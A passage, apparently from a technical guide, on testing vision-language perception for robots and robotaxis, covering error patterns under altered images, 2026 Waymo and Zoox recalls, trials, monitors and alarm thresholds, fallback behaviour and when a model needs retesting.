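| YOLO11s | 93% | 95% |
| YOLO-World | 86% | 89% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 86% | 76% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 97% | 58% |
| Grounding DINO, tiny | 78% | 14% |
| InternVL3-2B | 98% | 13% |
| Grounding DINO, base | 54% | 3% |

On familiar images, all seven models failed mostly by missing the person. On Waymo scenes, InternVL3-2B and both versions of Grounding DINO failed mostly by drawing a box around something else. The tiny version of Grounding DINO failed about equally often on both sets (64% and 62%), so someone looking only at its failure rate would have missed the change. Three other models, which write box coordinates as ordinary text, almost always drew a box on both sets.

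Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes more dangerous, because a system that receives no box can at least tell that something is missing. For the crossing robot, it depends on the proposition:

| Proposition | Model draws no box | Model draws a box in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| "The light is green" | Robot waits | Robot may cross on red |
| "No car is coming" | Robot may cross in front of a car | Robot waits |

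If the model draws the "car" box around a parked trailer instead of the approaching car, the robot still correctly waits, even though the model has located the wrong object. The change that Liang and colleagues found would therefore make it more dangerous for the robot to act on "the light is green" and less dangerous to act on "no car is coming". A team can look for this change by recording where the model's wrong boxes are, as well as how many errors it makes, for every condition in the sampling plan.

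The evidence for this effect is narrower than the evidence for the loss of accuracy. Liang and colleagues classified errors only on the altered images, so ordinary rain or darkness might not change the errors in the same way. They also designed the alterations using familiar images. On Waymo scenes, an alteration may have been just strong enough to move a box without removing it, which would produce the same pattern.

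### Robotaxi recalls in 2026

Robotaxi companies test their vehicles far more than most robot builders can, but the vehicles still meet conditions that their software handles badly. In the United States, companies must report safety recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so several of the 2026 cases are on record.

On 20 June, an empty robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox drove into heavy smoke at a fire in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. Zoox's own account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The smoke hid the scene, and nobody had put out cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped, and a remote employee guided it back out. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no other such event. It recalled the software on 105 vehicles and released an update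 on 15 July.

Zoox wrote that the software might not "detect and respond to" heavy smoke, which could mean a failure of perception, decision-making or both. Zoox left the field for the cause blank. The regulator's acknowledgement letter, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), is slightly more specific and describes a failure to detect the smoke. Other companies may have similar trouble. The Next Web reports that, days before the recall became public, NHTSA's administrator had told developers to stop their cars interfering with emergency crews and listed failure to recognise smoke and flares among the problems.

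NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo's first recall over closed freeway lanes. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo had resumed freeway driving by the end of June.

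The problem came back in the autumn, with at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. On 6 November Waymo issued an update to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later three cars drove into coned-off lanes. None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. On the same day it issued a second recall because its cars did not always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. It was still working on a fix at the end of November.

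These cases show that testing before release had not established how the cars would behave in smoke or at closed lanes. Waymo's cases also show that an update aimed at a known problem may not fix it. The incidents came in clusters, with five in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. Such clusters are expected when a fleet runs the same software, and they are another reason not to treat errors as independent.

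Neither the Zoox report nor Waymo's report on construction zones identifies the network or sensor involved, so they don't show that a grounding model was at fault. Waymo says that in the May incidents the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. If only the second happened, perception may have worked correctly.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an earlier Waymo recall of cars that, on fast roads, could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and then slow down without stopping. The failure came after detection, so more images of floods in the labelled set would not have prevented it.

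The reports on smoke and construction zones also give no error rates, because they count the failures but not the closed lanes and smoky streets that the cars handled correctly. They don't describe the tests before release either, so the software may never have been tested on images of heavy smoke, or it may have passed on plenty of them.

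## Trials, monitoring and renewed validation

The image test covers only single images, one version of the model and the conditions in the labelled set. The robot also has to act on the model's answers in time, and its software and surroundings keep changing. Builders therefore test the whole robot before release, monitor it in use and repeat the image test after certain changes.

### What trials of the whole robot add

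In an image test, a correct answer scores the same however long it takes, but at a crossing the light can change before the model answers. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026), one model queried over a network took a median of 11.3 seconds per answer.

Trials also include feedback, because the robot's movements affect its next images. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, drove a small camera-steered car around an indoor track. A separate network predicted from each image whether the car would still be close to its proper line a moment later. In some runs they disturbed the steering or delayed the images. Each frame looked normal on its own, but the car drifted off its usual path, and the camera then recorded views that were missing from normal driving.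 The network's ability to separate safe frames from unsafe ones fell from 0.94 to 0.76 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), a drop that a test on photographs from normal driving would not have revealed.

Trials show whether the robot recovers from a wrong answer. Recovery depends partly on where the error happens. In simulations from *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the same rate of perception failures did more harm during fast driving on open road than at intersections.

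Trials can't replace the image test, mainly because they produce too few cases. At 20 crossings a day, the delivery robot needs 15 days to make 300 crossings. If it never starts on red, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1% per crossing, provided the crossings are independent. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000 crossings without a start on red, or more than four years. The team can also collect photographs of red lights in fog from all over the city, while a trial includes only the weather and streets of those weeks.

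A trial can also go well for reasons unrelated to perception. For example, a robot that always crosses on red may never meet a car if the road is quiet.

### A safe driver that ignores the camera

De Curtò and colleagues found a clear case of this in highway-env, a simple driving simulator. They ran each of several fixed policies through 32 episodes:

| Policy | Episodes with a crash | Average distance |
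|---|---|---|
| Always slow down | 3.1% | 514 m |
| Scripted controller that knows the true positions | 37.5% | 445 m |
| Random actions | 78.1% | 339 m |
| Always go straight on | 100% | 146 m |

The policy that always slowed down crashed once, and the scripted controller crashed 12 times. De Curtò and colleagues call the scripted controller a weak reference because it drives straight on at high speed by default, so the comparison does not justify driving without a camera. But a vision-language model that answered "slow" to every image would appear to perform very well in this simulator.

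In another of their experiments, a vision-language model chose the general direction and a conventional program did the steering. The vehicle had no collisions in 25 runs, because the simulator gave the steering program the obstacles' positions. In a harder set of runs without those positions, it collided in 11 of 32.

Builders can guard against this by running a few fixed policies through the same trial. For the crossing robot, one policy could wait forever and never break the rule. Another could cross at random, getting about half its crossings right if the light is green half the time. The trial is informative about perception only if the real controller does much better than both, counting completed crossings as well as violations.

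### Checking that the answer depends on the image

De Curtò and colleagues also changed the image while keeping the text of the question the same. Their main checks were these:

| Image given to the model | What a different answer shows |
|---|---|
| The same image again | How often the model changes its answer for no reason |
| Plain grey or random pixels | That the image has some effect |
| Another frame from the same scenario | That this particular frame matters |
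| A frame from a different scenario | That the type of scene matters |
| A mirror image | Whether "left" and "right" swap, as they should |

The models failed in different ways. SmolVLM output the same action for a grey rectangle as for the real road 90% of the time. MiniCPM-V-4.5 passed the grey-image check perfectly, with an output of "stop" for all 144 grey images and "slow" for 142 of the 144 real ones. But when it received a frame from another scenario, its output stayed the same 98.6% of the time, so it was distinguishing roads from blank images and very little else.

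Kimi-K3's answer to a grey image differed from its answer to the real one in 77% of cases, but in the repeat check its answer also changed 79% of the time when it was given the identical image twice. The differences with the grey image were therefore just noise and do not show that the model responded strongly to the image.

The best of the models queried over a network, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, responded to distance. The vehicle ahead was a median of 5 metres away when the model answered "stop", 27 metres when it answered "slow" and 33 metres when it answered "left". But it never answered "right", even for mirrored copies of the 50 images for which it had answered "left", so "left" in effect meant that the road was clear.

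The crossing robot's builders can adapt these checks with little effort. The detector should find no green light in a plain grey image. If the builders paint over the lit lamp in a photograph, the score for "green" should fall. If they swap a green frame for a red one from the same crossing, the answer should change. Mirroring a photograph should not change the answer to "the light is green", but the model should now report that a car approaching from the left is approaching from the right. These checks can expose a model that ignores the relevant part of the image, but passing them doesn't establish how accurate the model is.

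### Six local models and a narrower task

De Curtò and colleagues then tested six models that they ran on their own hardware. They gave the models a clearer view from above, with a 10-metre ruler and a legend. All six failed the test, which required a model both to recognise when the vehicle ahead was close and to give consistent answers for mirrored scenes.

A conventional program, written to rule out a problem with the images, measured distances from the same pixels. It was off by 9 centimetres on average and handled every mirror image correctly.

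| Perception | Accuracy for "vehicle ahead is close" | Left and right swapped correctly | Crashes in 12 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87% | 10% | 1 |
| Gemma 4-12B | 86% | 0% | 8 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 64% | 2% | 1 |
| Ministral 3-8B | 53% | 13% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50% | 0% (one case) | 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45% | 12% | 1 |

The accuracy column gives balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on close vehicles and accuracy on distant ones. The number of crashes was a poor measure of accuracy. The program with perfect accuracy crashed twice, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which did worse than guessing, crashed once. Qwen3.5-9B crashed only once because its output was "slow" in 308 of 310 decisions.

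Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, were still useful for the narrower task of deciding whether there was a hazard ahead. De Curtò and colleagues gave each model the original and the mirrored image, and counted a hazard if at least two of the four answers reported one. They chose the models and the voting rule on 16 frames and tested them on 272 others. Balanced accuracy was 0.954, with a 95% interval of 0.895 to 0.990 that allows for frames from the same episode.

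Passing evenly split votes to a conventional controller raised balanced accuracy to 0.973 on the remaining 82% of frames, but it removed only false alarms. The published rates imply that the detector missed 9 of 212 hazards. Passing on ties caught none of these, because a missed hazard gets at most one hazard vote and so never ties. Accepting only unanimous votes reduced the misses to about one, but the detector then covered only 65% of frames.

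This result comes from simulated overhead images, and the voting scheme was designed after the models' answers had been collected. But it supports giving a model one proposition that a team can test and leaving steering to a different program.

### What a monitor can measure

A monitor computes a number from recent images or answers and raises an alarm when that number passes a threshold. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) aims to separate good runs from failing ones and to raise the alarm early. These aims conflict because a lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones.

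**Unusual images.** Mao and colleagues trained a network to compress and redraw images from normal driving. It redraws unfamiliar images badly, so the redrawing error shows how unusual an image is. They tested this on the small car with darkness, blur, disturbed steering and delayed images. On the same scale as before, the redrawing error scored 0.83 at separating normal images from changed ones. The safety predictor's confidence scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing, so a team that monitored only confidence would have missed most of these changes.

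*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) lists three ways to measure how unsure a language model is: the probabilities of its output words, the confidence it states, and the agreement between its repeated answers. For robots, Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, also monitors inconsistent movements and lack of progress on the task, which requires no examples of failures. Checking for inconsistency misses errors that a model makes consistently, such as reporting a green shop sign as a green light in every frame.

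A robot can record every day, without any labels, the share of its answers that are "uncertain" because they fall between the two thresholds. In the earlier table of 1,000 traffic-light images, that share was 9%. A rise in this share deserves attention. So does a sudden fall, since the robot arm that Singh and colleagues tested refused fewer movements when extra noise made it less safe.

All of these can miss a wrong answer with a high score on an ordinary-looking image, so people still have to label a random sample from time to time.

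### Setting the alarm level

Suppose a robot's vision-language model processes 200 independent images a day and usually answers "uncertain" for 18 of them, or 9%. The team wants to know if that share doubles.

| Alarm if the count is above | False alarms on normal days | Chance of detecting a doubling in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6% | 99% |
| 27 | 1.3% | 94% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 84% |

With a limit of 27, one robot raises a false alarm about every eleven weeks, but a fleet of 100 raises more than one a day. Using consecutive video frames would increase the rate, so the team should space the images out.

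The more often a monitor checks for failure, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm during a run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* includes a monitor that asks a general vision-language model at every step whether the robot is failing, and counts the whole run as a failure after a single "yes". If the model wrongly answered "yes" on 1% of normal steps, and these errors were independent, the monitor would raise a false alarm in about 63% of successful 100-step runs.

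For signals that change during a task, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, set the alarm level with conformal prediction. They used robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models:

1. A small network reads the robot model's internal activity and outputs a risk score at every time step *t*.
2. The team runs the robot and keeps the scores from successful runs.
3. It calculates the average score *μ*ₜ of those runs at each step.
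4. It adds a margin *q*, chosen so that only a share *α* of successful runs should trigger an alarm.
5. In use, the monitor raises an alarm when the risk score exceeds *μ*ₜ + *q*.

A lower *α* gives a wider margin, with fewer false alarms and more missed failures. The number of successful calibration runs limits how low *α* can go. For one robot model, Rajaprakash and colleagues had 14 such runs under ordinary conditions, so the usual conformal method can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 15, or about 7%.

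### When the monitor's calibration fails

An alarm level set in one place may be wrong in another, like a detector's threshold. In new conditions, successful runs may get higher risk scores, causing false alarms, or failing runs may get lower ones, causing missed failures.

Rajaprakash and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the conditions in advance. They added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to some of the runs used for training and calibrating the monitor. Then they tested it on a real arm under stronger changes, including new tasks and different lighting. The figures below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over nine values of *α*:

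| Robot model | Monitor without varied runs | SAFECAST | Alarm in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.409 | 0.541 | 0.732 |
| π0-FAST | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.765 |

The varied runs helped both robots. But for π0, a monitor that raised an alarm in every run would have had a better F1 score, because about 58% of the runs failed. Such a monitor would be useless, since the robot could never finish a task. The policy that always slows down has the same problem, and the solution here is also to include constant alarms in the comparison and report false alarms separately from misses.

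Varying the conditions doesn't restore the conformal guarantee, as Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge. Like reweighting, it can't cover changes missing from the data.

Mao and colleagues instead adjust the confidence of each prediction as conditions change. They convert a confidence *p* into

*p*′ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*T*)),

where the "temperature" *T* increases with the redrawing error. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81. They fitted the adjustment on synthetic disturbances of other kinds, such as fog and pixelation, so the four test conditions were new to it.

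| Method | Average gap between confidence and actual frequency |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.274 |
| One fixed temperature | 0.218 |
| Best existing method | 0.184 |
| Average over nine slightly altered copies of the image | 0.162 |
| The same average, with a temperature based on unusualness | 0.116 |

A gap of 0.116 means that the stated confidence was still off by almost 12 percentage points on average. That was about the same as on normal images (0.121), so the adjustment removed most of the extra error from the new conditions but not the error already present on normal images.

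This formula would be dangerous with the crossing controller's thresholds because it moves every score towards 0.5, which is above the true threshold of 0.45. A false "green" with a score of 0.95 could never fall into the uncertain band. The red light that Grounded-SAM detected as green with a score of 0.4 would have its score raised to 0.47 at *T* = 3, and the robot would cross. A team using this adjustment would need a true threshold well above 0.5.

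### What a false alarm costs

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured whether acting on alarms did more good than harm. They simulated robot arms, saved the full state at many points in each run, and replayed the rest of the run from those points with different responses. When the response was to stop and start again, a false alarm wasted a run that would have succeeded.

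Their figures for one robot model work out as follows for 1,000 runs, with the cost of one restart as the unit:

- 137 runs fail. The monitor catches 121 of them and saves about 0.09 units on each by stopping early, or 11 units in all.
- 863 runs would succeed. The monitor interrupts 7.25% of them, or 63, at a cost of about 1.24 units each, or 78 units in all.

The robot would have done better without the monitor, which would have broken even only with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Even if it had recognised every failure at the first step, the break-even rate would have been only 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the robot model and on when the false alarms occurred.

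One monitor's threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate using other runs of the same tasks, but the rate on the test runs was 7.25%. Another monitor, which uses the robot model's internal activity, was tested on new tasks and had an average false-alarm rate of 26.5%. A team should therefore measure the false-alarm rate again on new runs, and preferably on new tasks, before relying on the target rate.

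Every failure in these simulations was a robot running out of time, so failing to detect one did very little harm. If a missed failure could put the crossing robot in front of a car, many more false alarms would be acceptable, as long as the response to an alarm was itself safe.

Alarms also tended to come too late. Only 14 of 66 failed runs had any point from which simply carrying on had a reasonable chance of success. Each monitor raised its alarm after the last such point in more than half of those 14 runs.

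### Looking again

The easiest response at the kerb is to take another image. Bhatt and colleagues' robot does this whenever its perception score is below 0.7, by turning its camera, switching to another or waiting briefly. This raised the average score on their 50 real street scenes from 0.842 to 0.936.

The increase doesn't prove that the robot recognised objects better, because if a robot keeps trying until the score passes 0.7, the average rises even if the scores are meaningless. Random numbers between 0 and 1 average 0.5, but if we redraw each one until it exceeds 0.7, they average 0.85. The accuracy figures from Bhatt and colleagues' simulator test are more relevant, although that test may have been very small. A team can find out whether a second look helps its own robot by labelling the scenes and counting errors before and after it.

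Looking again helps most when the cause of the problem can change. A bus blocking the traffic signal will move on, but a green shop sign will still be there after a short wait, so the robot needs a different angle. A second look also does little for a robot that plans badly. Better images raised the average score of Bhatt and colleagues' plans only from 0.279 to 0.306, but the score reached 0.955 after they trained the planner further.

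They then set a threshold of 0.7 and held back any plan that scored below it. Four of the 50 plans broke a driving rule, and all four scored below the threshold, so the share of violations fell from 8% to zero. With at most 46 plans left, the true share could still be as high as 6%.

### Handing over or calling a person

A simpler controller can take over if it doesn't depend on whatever has failed. At the crossing, it might use the traffic signal's timing data instead of the camera, because another program that reads the same image would be affected by the same glare.

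The simpler controller needs its own test. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried a fixed routine in which the arm pauses, lets go of the object if necessary, pulls back and starts again. For one robot model, this raised the number of failed runs with a good chance of recovery from 14 to 33 out of 66. In another setting, with noisier movements, it lowered that number from 51 to 41 out of 87.

A person can deal with situations that nobody planned for, but only if someone is available. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights in much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation piled up and the delays added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic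 during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. Stanford CIS points out that some of them blocked each other. Freeing one car could mean moving another first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

Staffing should therefore depend on the busiest hour. If 500 robots each ask for help once every five hours and each request takes a minute, two people can handle the 100 requests an hour. If a power cut makes every robot ask four times an hour, the company needs 34 people to handle 2,000 requests an hour.

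### When stopping is dangerous

The crossing controller does nothing when it is uncertain, which is safe at the kerb. But if it follows the same rule after the robot has stepped off, a moment of glare could leave the robot standing in a traffic lane.

When a vehicle can't continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. For a car, this often means pulling over and stopping. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that stopping in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe, and that the risk is lower on slower roads. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a vehicle can't minimise risk without first assessing its surroundings.

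*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of harm or obstruction by automated vehicles. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in a San Francisco neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. In 2025, a food delivery robot hesitated while crossing a road and held up a fire engine. In 2026, a driverless car stopped near a shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew. But moving on isn't always safer. In one case, an automated car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had just hit.

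The response therefore has to depend on where the robot is. Suppose the road is 12 metres wide and the robot travels at 1 metre a second:

| Position when the alarm comes | Response |
|---|---|
| At the kerb | Wait and look again |
| 2 metres into the road | Back up, if the way is clear |
| 8 metres into the road | Finish crossing, which takes 4 seconds |
| Anywhere, with a person or obstacle in the way | Stop and call for help |

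The builders can represent these positions as separate states in the controller and add a rule such as "never stand still on the road unless something is in the way". The model checker can then confirm that the controller follows the rule, assuming that the robot knows its position and detects obstacles. The robot needs a second source of this information, such as a laser scanner, because glare that hides the signal may also hide a pedestrian.

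It also helps to do most of the checking before the robot leaves the kerb, where a false alarm costs only a few seconds.

### Changes that require a new test

Suppose the crossing robot passed its image test by never reporting "green" for any of 300 independent red lights in each condition, so its false-positive rate is below about 1% in each. Later changes can void that result completely or affect only part of it.

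| Change | What the team needs to do |
|---|---|
| New camera, lens or mounting height | Set new thresholds and alarm levels, then photograph 300 new red lights in every condition |
| New model version | Run it on the existing labelled images, set new thresholds, then test on 300 unused red lights in every condition |
| New phrase with the same meaning | The same as for a new model version |
| New phrase with a different meaning | Relabel the images first, then do the same |
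| New crossing in the tested city | Record several red phases from the kerb, without crossing |
| New city | Photograph 300 red lights at different crossings in every condition |
| New season | Photograph 300 red lights in each condition that the first test lacked, such as snow |
| Higher true threshold | Recalculate recall and waiting times from the stored scores |
| Lower true threshold | Test on 300 unused red lights in every condition |
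| Faster robot or higher frame rate | Recalculate the risk per crossing and repeat the trial, but not the image test |

These numbers are for a limit of 1%. For the stricter limit of 0.05% worked out earlier, each 300 becomes about 6,000.

A model that runs on another company's servers can change without notice. Partly for this reason, De Curtò and colleagues ran their whole set of checks on such models twice, half an hour apart. A robot team can send the model the same few hundred images every day and stop the robot if the scores change by more than they usually vary. After an announced update, the team can look for new errors by running both versions on a large store of unlabelled images and having people check only those that the new version labels green and the old one did not. These will include every new false "green" in the store.

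Prompt wording also mattered in de Curtò and colleagues' tests. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave its most common answer 37% of the time with their basic prompt, 96% when they added a few examples, and 93% when they instead warned it not to give the same answer to every image.

A new crossing in the tested city needs only a short check, as long as the labelled crossings were a fair sample of that city. The check is meant to find permanent local problems, such as a green sign behind the signal.

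Raising the true threshold can't add false positives on the same frames, but it can lower recall. The robot may then miss a whole green phase and wait through another red one, with more chances for a false "green". If it processes 40 red frames instead of 20 at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, its chance of staying put through all of them falls from 99% to 98%.
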